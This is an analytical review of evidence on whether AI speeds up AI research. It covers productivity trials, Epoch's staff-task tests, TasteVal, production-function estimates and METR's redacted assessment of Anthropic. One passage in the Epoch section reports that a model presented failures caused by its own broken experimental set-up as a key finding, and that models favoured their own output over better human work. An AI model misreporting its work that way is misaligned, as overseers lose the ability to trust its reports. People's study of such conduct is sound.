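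The follow-up gives little support to either the companies' public claims or their low autonomy findings. Staff at AI companies probably resemble the developers METR couldn't recruit, so a small measured effect is weak evidence against a company's claim that its productivity has doubled. But developers' refusals to take part aren't good evidence for such a claim either, because they reflect what developers expect from AI, and those expectations were wrong in the 2025 trial.

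METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, trials that give everyone the same fixed tasks, and trials that randomize people instead of tasks. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI companies run their own randomized comparisons to learn whether AI is automating safety research as fast as capabilities research, though they warn that this takes much more effort than a survey. In such a trial, the employer could decide which tasks to include, so staff could not hold back tasks they dread doing without AI.

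### A company that doubled its pull requests

Field studies avoid the refusals because researchers observe ordinary work and nobody has to give up AI. But without random assignment, it is harder to tell what AI caused. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit how much its developers could use commercial AI tools.

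The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate AI's part in the increase, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months. They estimated a gain of about 1.5 times. About 12% of that gain came when developers first used AI, and the rest came as they used it more.

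The remaining increase affected all developers at once in early 2026, so it could have come from better models and automated review or from something unrelated to AI. He and colleagues conclude that AI multiplied the company's output of pull requests by between 1.5 and 2.09. Two stricter statistical methods estimated average gains from adopting AI of only about 14% and 18%, and neither was clearly different from zero. These methods attribute the steep rise of early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI adoption, which He and colleagues think understates an effect that grows with use.

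By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, similar to the share Anthropic reports for its own code. The number of pull requests at the company in the study roughly doubled, though some of that increase may have had nothing to do with AI.

The extra pull requests seem to have been real work. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers had not simply split the same changes into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance, and the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise.

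However, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. A team reverses a change when somebody notices that it was a mistake, and fewer people were looking closely. As He and colleagues acknowledge, the flat reversal rate is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it would miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. Monthly spending on Claude Code also rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

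He and colleagues regard their result as closer to an upper bound than an industry average, because the company was so well placed to benefit. It may not be an upper bound for AI companies, whose staff get new models first and probably use them more. The heaviest quarter of users gained about threefold, average users gained 5% to 26%, and light users gained nothing, though this may be partly because productive people use AI more. The gain from adoption was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and about 12% in older ones, where it was not clearly different from zero. This difference fits the slowdown METR found on mature projects, and suggests that an AI company would gain more on new research code than on its oldest systems.

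There is some evidence that people at AI developers also review less code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 public repositories from AI developers and larger organisations with AI projects. Someone other than the code's author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no traceable AI use. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traceable AI use. This gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with which contributors use AI than with how people treat its code. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The paper does not cover the private repositories where companies build their best models.

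### From code to released software

A merged pull request is only a step towards a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. It matched each new user of a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three generations.

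| What the researchers counted | Amount per developer, compared with no AI = 1 |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for use) | 1.3 |

The 180% rise in commits came with only a 30% rise in releases. Demirer told MIT Sloan that people report doing "in a matter of minutes what used to take an entire day". Such reports can be accurate about writing code even if the developer releases only slightly more software.

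Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by human bottlenecks. AI writes the code, but people still have to review it and decide what to release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25 at each stage, which means that a large amount of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both inputs have equal weight, which is an assumption chosen for illustration, the output of a stage is

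$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where X is the work coming into the stage and H is the human effort there, both equal to 1 before AI. Doubling X raises the output by 21%. An unlimited amount of X raises it by only 26%, because the human effort has not changed.

Each release may now contain more than it used to, in which case the number of releases understates the gain. App stores provide a partial check. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four large software marketplaces they studied since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have discovered them yet.

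This study shows that code output can grow many times over while finished work increases only a little, which makes the system cards' low autonomy findings easier to believe. The 30% figure doesn't carry over to a frontier AI developer, though, because the study doesn't cover software that companies use only internally. A script for an experiment, for example, needs no release and no customers. AI companies also have different bottlenecks, including computing power and deciding which results to believe.

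### Grading models on an employee's work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could do its staff's work by themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as planning a research project and designing a graphic. Epoch graded the models' work against the requirements it would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that it could safely hand the task over. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65% each.

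Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of the models' work if a person had submitted it. The models may have met the easier requirements, so the 65% figure does not mean they are 65% of the way to automating the work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. In another, Epoch showed Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style, but the model still produced a cluttered chart. Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

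*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so benchmark scores did not predict which model would do the work better. Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on that index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

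On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is worrying for companies that use models to review other models' output. The models did better on narrower work, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

These results support Anthropic's finding that its models cannot substitute for its research staff. They are less relevant to the pace of progress, because Epoch tested models working alone and an 82% draft may save an employee a lot of time. Epoch's work also differs from Anthropic's, since Epoch studies AI without building frontier models and some of its tasks, such as graphic design, have little to do with research at an AI company.

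### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results, a skill much closer to the core of AI research. Its eight problems cover areas such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test proposes the experiments, and a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. This separates the choice of experiments from coding ability.

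Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and the same limit of 40 hours on one H100 chip. They could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline. The main measure is

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{computing time the expert needed to reach a score}}{\text{computing time the model needed to reach the same score}}$$

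The multiplier is the time an expert took to reach a score divided by the time the model took, so it is 2 if the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The models' final scores have risen much more slowly, doubling relative to the expert's final score about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration. A model can match an expert's result in half the time and then improve little after that. The 2.3 figure is also partly indirect, because Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with the earlier Claude Opus 5.0 and then convert the result using Opus 5.0's performance relative to the experts.

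This is the best support in any of these studies for the companies' public claims, because choosing experiments is research and not just coding. But a multiplier of 2.3 would not come close to doubling the pace of overall progress. If Opus 5.5 chose every experiment at a company and made its computing power go 2.3 times as far, with nothing else changed, research would be about 1.45 times as fast and overall progress about 1.3 times as fast, according to Redwood Research's formula. These estimates may be too high, since a frontier developer's researchers know their own problems better than recruited experts who had 4 to 16 hours to read up on a field. They may also be too low, because Jaffe and Sherburn think that spending as much on the model as on the experts could improve its results substantially.

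### Measurable goals and open-ended judgment

Opus 5.5 beat the best expert attempts on TasteVal, while no model could do any of Epoch's tasks to an employee's standard. The most likely explanation is that TasteVal gives the model feedback. The model sees a new score after each submission, so a bad idea uses up some computing time and the model can try something else. A research plan has no such score. When GPT-6 Astra set its output limit too low, it got no feedback showing that the experiment was broken. On TasteVal, a mistake like that would probably have lowered the score and prompted another attempt.

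The two tests also cover different kinds of judgment. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but TasteVal supplies the problem, so it doesn't test the first of these. They deliberately chose tasks that are easy to verify and give quick feedback. Several of Epoch's tasks require the model to work out what matters, such as which findings to emphasise or what a reader needs from a chart.

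Scoring widens the gap further. The compute multiplier is an average, so a fast result on one problem can make up for a weak result on another, and some faults don't affect the score at all. At Epoch, one serious mistake makes a piece of work unacceptable.

Staff at a frontier developer do both kinds of work. Making a training run faster or raising a benchmark score resembles TasteVal, and the models' strength there is consistent with the companies' reports of large gains. Deciding which benchmark is worth raising, or noticing that a surprising result comes from a flaw in the set-up, resembles Epoch's tasks. Nobody has published how much of a frontier developer's research is of each kind, so we can't assume that either the 2.3 or the 82% represents the research as a whole.

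## Calculating research speed from code output

The experiments all took place outside the largest AI companies, while Anthropic's counts of merged code come from inside one. Economists can turn such a count into an estimate of how much faster research goes by using a production function, a standard formula for how several inputs, such as code and planning, combine into one output. Nobody has tested the assumptions behind these estimates at an AI company, but the estimates give an idea of how much code output could grow before the pace of AI progress doubled.

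### The limit when coding is free

Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and the other half reading, planning experiments, interpreting results and sitting in meetings. If AI makes coding ten times as fast and the researcher does the same work as before, a week's work takes 0.55 of a week, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the rest would still take half a week, so the work would go only twice as fast.

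Amdahl's law says that the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much the whole can speed up. Anthropic used it in June 2026 to explain its bottleneck in code review, and also said that staff were coming up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company could pursue. Under Redwood Research's formula, a researcher uplift of 2 produces an overall acceleration of about 1.3.

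Anthropic's staff must be doing a different mix of work, with much more code in it, because their code output rose eightfold. If they were simply doing the same work faster, their code output would have risen by the same factor as everything else they do, so it would have doubled at most. Estimating the value of this change requires a model in which the mix of work can vary.

### Kwa's rule

Kwa, the METR researcher who looked for distortions in the eightfold figure, published such a model in July 2026. In its simplest form,

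$$U = M^{\beta}$$

where U is the researcher uplift, M is the code output multiple and β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

The rule comes from the most common production function, Cobb-Douglas, in which research output is the amount of code raised to the power β, multiplied by the amount of other work raised to the power 1 − β. When β is a half and the other work stays the same, each doubling of code raises research output by 41%, so an eightfold rise in code, which is three doublings, multiplies research output by about 2.8.

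Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding because that was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. He is quite unsure of this figure, and the uplift depends heavily on it. The uplift is 1.9 if the share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%.

### Why substitution hardly matters at eight times the code

Cobb-Douglas also assumes a fixed value for how easily code can replace other work, and nobody knows the real value for AI research. Kwa compares two extremes, in which code and other work might be like left and right shoes, where more of one is nearly useless without more of the other, or like butter and margarine, where either will do. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 for the shoes, 1 for Cobb-Douglas, and higher for things that replace each other more easily.

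For an eightfold rise in code output, the uplift depends little on σ. When σ is low, code is a poor substitute for other work, so researchers would write eight times as much of it only if AI had made coding extremely fast. At σ = 0.5, they must be coding 23 times as fast per hour and spending only 17% of their time on it. They put the time they save into other work, and the uplift is 2.75.

If code is a good substitute for other work, researchers spend more of their time coding. At σ = 2 they spend 83% of their time on it, so they would produce eight times as much code if AI made them only 4.8 times as fast at coding. The uplift is then 2.91, almost the same.

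The closeness of these results is partly luck. Near σ = 1, Kwa's model gives

$$\ln U \approx \beta \ln M + \beta(1-\beta)\left[\frac{(\ln M)^2}{2} - \ln M\right](\sigma - 1)$$

and the square bracket is zero when ln M = 2, which means a code multiple of about 7.4. Anthropic's 8 happens to be very close to that.

These uplifts are higher than those from the formula that Demirer and colleagues used for software production, which holds human effort fixed. In that formula, with a low elasticity of 0.25, unlimited AI output raises a stage's output by only 26%. In Kwa's model, researchers who no longer have to spend time coding can double the time they spend on everything else, so the same elasticity gives an uplift of 1.26 × 2, or about 2.5.

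### From researcher uplift to overall progress

Greenblatt's conversion formula supplies the remaining two steps, from uplift to research speed and from there to overall progress. For eight times the code,

$$2.83^{0.55} = 1.77, \qquad \tfrac{2}{3}\times 1.77 + \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.5$$

So eight times as much code corresponds to AI progress about 1.5 times as fast. Kwa's calculation stopped at 1.77. We calculated the last step, and all the figures below for overall acceleration that start from a code multiple, by combining the two men's formulas, so these are not published estimates.

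The exponent and the weights are Greenblatt's judgments, and nobody has measured them at an AI company. The table varies the exponent on labour over the range he finds plausible and shows the effect of dividing code output by 1.83, Kwa's rough figure for how much wordier AI code is. The 45 is the multiple in Anthropic's securities filing for the third quarter of 2026.

| Code output multiple | Researcher uplift | Overall acceleration, exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
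|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 8, less wordiness | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 45 | 6.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 45, less wordiness | 5.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

Eight times the code less than doubles the pace of overall progress, whichever exponent one picks, and changing the weights doesn't alter that. The overall speedup of 1.5 assumes that research drives two thirds of AI progress. It would be 1.4 if research drove half and 1.6 if it drove four fifths.

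Kwa estimates that progress doubles at a researcher uplift of about 3.5, compared with 5.3 in Redwood Research's version, because he leaves out the larger training runs. Anthropic's threshold is about AI progress as a whole, so 5.3 is the better guide to when the company would reach it. By Kwa's rule, an uplift of 5.3 takes 28 times as much code. A company whose engineers merge 25 times as much useful code as before could therefore truthfully report that its progress hasn't doubled.

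Kwa would find that situation alarming anyway, because computing power also triples every year. By Greenblatt's exponents, that multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year without any help from AI. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while uplift reached 3.5, Kwa calculates that research would go 5.1 times as fast, even though AI's contribution alone would not yet have doubled its speed. Some of that growth would only make up for ideas getting harder to find, as it did before AI agents existed.

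### Repeating the calculation for 45 times the code

The multiple of 45 may include scripts and other code that the multiple of 8 left out. But if the two are comparable, the central estimate of overall acceleration is 2.2, or 1.9 after correcting for wordiness. Only the uncorrected estimate exceeds a doubling, so the code count can't show whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold.

The result also happened to be insensitive to σ at 8, but at 45 the same change in σ moves it about forty times as much.

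| σ | Uplift at 8 times the code | Uplift at 45 times | Time spent coding at 45 times | Overall acceleration at 45 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 3.7 | 4% | 1.7 |
| 0.7 | 2.80 | 4.9 | 19% | 1.9 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 6.7 | 50% | 2.2 |
| 1.5 | 2.86 | 9.6 | 84% | 2.6 |
| 2 | 2.91 | 12.2 | 96% | 3.0 |

Kwa suggested that Anthropic could narrow down σ by measuring how its staff divide their time. This would have made little difference to the June figure, but it might be the most useful number the company could add for the autumn figure. Anthropic would have to decide what counts as coding, since its engineers increasingly direct agents and review their work. Kwa dismissed a coding share of 3.5% as implausibly low for the spring. I'd be less quick to dismiss 4% for the autumn if coding means typing, but the model's coding share should include all the time spent producing code, including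 time spent directing agents.

### What the extra code is worth

These calculations assume that a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as a line in 2024. Wordiness is the easiest problem to correct for, but the correction needed may be growing. Kwa points out that if coding speeds up enough, researchers will no longer have time to read the code, and it could become more bloated. Anthropic could check for this by having a model remove every unneeded line from samples of old and new code, then comparing what share of each is left.

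AI also probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Kwa's second version of the model accounts for this by assuming that the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code. If half of all coding time used to go to low-stakes code, an eightfold increase in total code output means that low-stakes code is written 23 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. Over the range of splits he finds plausible, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. Correcting for wordiness as well lowers it to between 1.8 and 2.1, or about 1.3 overall.

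Kwa argues that even code barely worth having has a minimum value. If AI makes a task 25 times as fast and people choose to spend an hour on it, the result must be worth at least as much as what they could have written by hand in that hour. It is therefore worth at least a twenty-fifth of what 25 hours of ordinary coding would produce.

But the floor holds only if people spend their time sensibly. The rest of the model depends on the same assumption, because it infers the value of code from how much of it people choose to write. Kwa calls this assumption somewhat dubious. Coding with agents is often more fun than coding used to be, so people may do more of it. He expects the distortion to get worse as uplift grows. Some of the new code may also be for products, which could be an excellent use of an engineer's time for the business but do nothing for the next model.

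Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, gives these problems more weight. He suggested that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the eightfold rise in code output is closer to a 2.5-fold rise in useful code. Kwa's rule then gives an uplift of 1.6 and an overall acceleration of 1.2.

The study of GitHub developers is a rough test of the rule, and the result favours Rush. The developers produced 17.3 times as many lines with AI, which under the rule would give an uplift of about 4.2 if they too had spent half their time coding. Their releases rose by only 30%. Releases are a poor measure of research, but this rise is far below what the rule implies.

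Kwa assumed that AI helps only with coding, and counting its help with other tasks raises the estimate. If AI makes everything apart from coding 1.3 times as fast, the uplift he calculated for an eightfold increase in code rises from 2.83 to 3.22, and overall acceleration rises from 1.5 to 1.6. His central estimate of the uplift from coding agents alone is about 2.5.

Greenblatt's guesses were lower. In *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before Mythos Preview was announced, he put the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.6 at both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up in overall progress of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, but Anthropic already estimated at least 1.5 in its September system card for Opus 5.5. OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't seem to have published code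 output multiples, so the calculation can't be repeated for them.

### Working backwards from a doubling

Cotra works in the opposite direction, estimating the researchers' uplift from the finding in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Training runs aren't growing any faster, so better methods must be arriving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. She assumes that labour and computing power matter equally to research, which makes the uplift the square of the research speedup, or 4 to 9.

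So far this is nearly Greenblatt's calculation in reverse. She then gets to about 10 by accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose each improvement takes 10% more work than the one before. A lab then has to increase its research effort 2.6-fold every year to keep finding ten improvements a year, and 6.7-fold to keep finding twenty. If hiring and new chips still provide only a 2.6-fold increase, AI has to provide another factor of 2.6 each year on top of the initial speed-up.

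Without this effect, Greenblatt's formula converts an uplift of 10 into progress 2.7 times as fast, while Cotra gets progress twice as fast. If she is right, the 2.2-fold speedup calculated from 45 times as much code is also more than Anthropic could sustain.

An uplift of 10 is hard to get from code alone. Under Kwa's rule, it would take 100 times as much code, or 45 times as much plus a 2.2-fold speed-up in everything else researchers do. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which agrees well with her figure. This is weak support, since staff have probably overestimated their gains before.

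Her estimate also assumes that computing power for experiments hasn't grown faster than it used to. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power. If it does, Greenblatt's formula requires an uplift of only 2.5, rather than 5.3, for research to go 2.5 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration would then fall below half. Anthropic's internal records would show whether it expanded its research computing this way.

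Estimates of how much uplift a doubling requires vary widely. The table includes one from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, based on Greenblatt's understanding of its model. The last column applies Kwa's rule to each estimate.

| Estimate | Researcher uplift needed to double progress | Code output multiple needed |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research, exponent 0.7 | 3.7 | 14 |
| Redwood Research, exponent 0.55 | 5.3 | 28 |
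| AI Futures Project | About 8 | 64 |
| Cotra, after several months | About 10 | 100 |
| Redwood Research, exponent 0.3 | 21 | 450 |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | About 40 | 1,600 |

Anthropic's figure is ten times the uplift it reported for Mythos Preview. The company explained that promising ideas need testing at scale, which takes computing power. It cited its "best estimates" of how strongly progress responds to researcher output but did not publish them. If an uplift of 40 only doubles overall progress, then progress grows as uplift to the power 0.19. On that assumption, even 45 times the code would make progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

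That April estimate now looks too high. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by August Anthropic was saying publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". By the autumn, staff estimates of their own uplift had reached only a factor of about 12. If AI had doubled the pace of research by then, the April requirement was at least three times too high. If extra computing power accounted for much of the speedup, the April figure could be closer to correct.

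In April, Greenblatt asked Anthropic to publish its model for converting researcher uplift into research progress, or to let outsiders review it privately. A researcher uplift of 10 means progress 2.7 times as fast under his formula and about 1.5 times as fast under Anthropic's, so the company could measure uplift perfectly and still misjudge whether the threshold has been reached.

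## An outside assessment with access to internal data

In April, Greenblatt wanted Anthropic to let outsiders check its reasoning in private. The company did something close to that from August 12 to October 29, 2026, when METR researchers went through its internal records to find out whether its models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI. METR's assessment, published on November 5, comes closer than any other public evidence to an independent test of the two accounts, though Anthropic decided how much of the underlying data the public could see.

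### What METR saw, and on what terms

METR's assessment took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free model use, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

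The records of unreleased models were probably the most valuable part of METR's access. Brinsa reports that METR got the models' benchmark scores and the dates when most employees could start using them. A launch date is a poor guide to when a model began to help with research, because staff may have used it for months beforehand, and some models never launch. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on scores that Anthropic supplied. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but METR still got more access than it had expected.

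METR had better terms for the November assessment than for its October review of another part of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had seen only the risk report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. In November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR controlled the methods and conclusions and could disclose where a finding depended on redacted information.

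METR still wasn't fully independent. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic had invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. One member of the METR team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. However, Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so it is unlikely to have gone looking for one.

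### How the benchmark index works

METR's main public evidence is a series of scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed the original to put models on one scale even if they have taken different tests. It assigns each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and finds the values that best fit all the known scores under the rule

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

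where α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The curve flattens near the top. Raising α(C − D) from 0 to 1 increases the expected score from 50% to 73%, but raising it from 3 to 4 increases the score only from 95% to 98%. On a nearly saturated benchmark, a few answers can therefore greatly change the estimate of a model's ability. METR cautions that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

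The shape of the curve is also an assumption, in effect about how much harder some tasks in a benchmark are than others. The last few percentage points represent a large advance in ability only if the tasks that models still fail are much harder than the ones they solve.

"Twice as fast" on this scale means twice as many points per year. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of comments on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) puts the recent trend in METR's graph at about 29 points a year, which would make the earlier trend about 15. A steady rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, so with a slope twice as steep, the time horizon would double in about half the time.

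The index leaves out most open-ended work because benchmarks need gradable answers. It can also miss abilities that matter inside the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers an unreleased model, Model 2, which scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the index, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. On CoBench, a test of whether models can find the root cause of problems Anthropic's staff have already solved, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model that could fully substitute for its research staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't give it many general skills, which would explain why its index score was barely higher than Mythos 5's.

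Mythos 5 also did slightly worse on CoBench than the older Mythos Preview, at 54.8%, even though Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably. That filter should have put Mythos Preview at a disadvantage. The two models may be about equal at this kind of work, but a model that ranks higher on a general scale won't necessarily help more with research.

### The estimates of the pace

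In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then. At that rate, one year brings nearly two years of the earlier progress. Other ways of analyzing the data give quite different results.

| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
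| METR's analysis with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| dprkay's fit, with one jump and then a steeper trend | About 1.6 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty varies. Changing that assumption alone can move the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. So the benchmark scores alone can't rule out that progress has barely sped up or that its pace has nearly tripled.

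METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were at the time, which would make the later rise look too steep and put the true acceleration closer to 1.4. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores misleading and leave the 1.9 figure roughly unchanged.

The scores could show a faster trend or a single jump. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out a single jump, though someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one at Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after. Adding the latest of the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay finds that a jump combined with a steeper slope still fits quite well. In that version, the slope after Mythos Preview is about 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times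 if the change starts ten weeks later to allow time for the model to affect research.

Whether the gain came from a one-time jump or a steeper trend matters for forecasts, because only a steeper trend would continue. In August, Anthropic believed that AI had not caused the jump to Mythos, so the more of the year's gain came from that jump, the less of it can be attributed to AI speeding up AI research. dprkay still thinks METR is right that the current rate is about 2, but suspects that the rate rose to that level only recently and was closer to 1.5 for much of 2026.

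Most of the METR team settled on an estimate of about twice the earlier rate for well-specified tasks. They based it on the index and other evidence, including some that METR could not publish.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI had become the main factor by October 2026.

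If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress would have been 1.2 times as fast without AI. AI would then have multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7.

In the interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because an idea took a day or two to code, and that with AI's help they now test many more. But two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it probably the biggest factor. Another researcher favored an explanation that doesn't involve AI, which Anthropic redacted. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed.

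EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI drove the gain. According to Cotra, METR's reasons for the 80% figure are redacted, which makes it the hardest of the main results to check. Ruling out training compute also does not rule out Tadepalli's rival explanation, which concerns computing power for experiments.

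METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training fully autonomously, though researchers described "signs of life". This is probably the most useful result for comparing developers' claims with their system cards, because METR found both the advertised acceleration and the reported lack of autonomy at the same company in the same months. At Anthropic, at least, people directing AI seem to have sped up progress a great deal without the AI being able to take over their work.

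### The staff estimate of 12 times

Anthropic's staff gave a much larger number for their own work. In informal Slack polls, employees voted with emoji reactions on how much faster the most capable internal model made them, and the average in October was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

The number appears to have tripled since March, when the median answer in a poll of 130 research staff was about 4, but much of the rise could come from the method. People who vote in a chat channel choose to take part and can see how their colleagues have voted, and a few very high answers can pull up an average, as they did in the November 2025 staff survey.

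As a rough cross-check, Greenblatt's formula implies that an uplift of 12 would make overall progress about 2.9 times as fast, near the top of METR's range. An AI effect of 1.7, as in METR's central estimates, requires an uplift of only about 3.5. Cotra's estimate of the uplift needed for a doubling is much closer to what the staff reported. The Slack polls can't settle which calculation is right, because their questions were about speed, not value.

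### What Anthropic redacted

METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The items it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that readers therefore have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

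Anthropic said it aimed to redact confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

Full publication might not have produced agreement. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Still, outsiders could then have debated the interpretation. As it stands, they can redraw the trend lines on the index, as dprkay did, but they can only accept or reject the 80% figure.

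Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, highlights METR's conclusion that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outside readers can't tell whether METR found the limits weak or had too little evidence to judge. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to no report, and he supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the full evidence.

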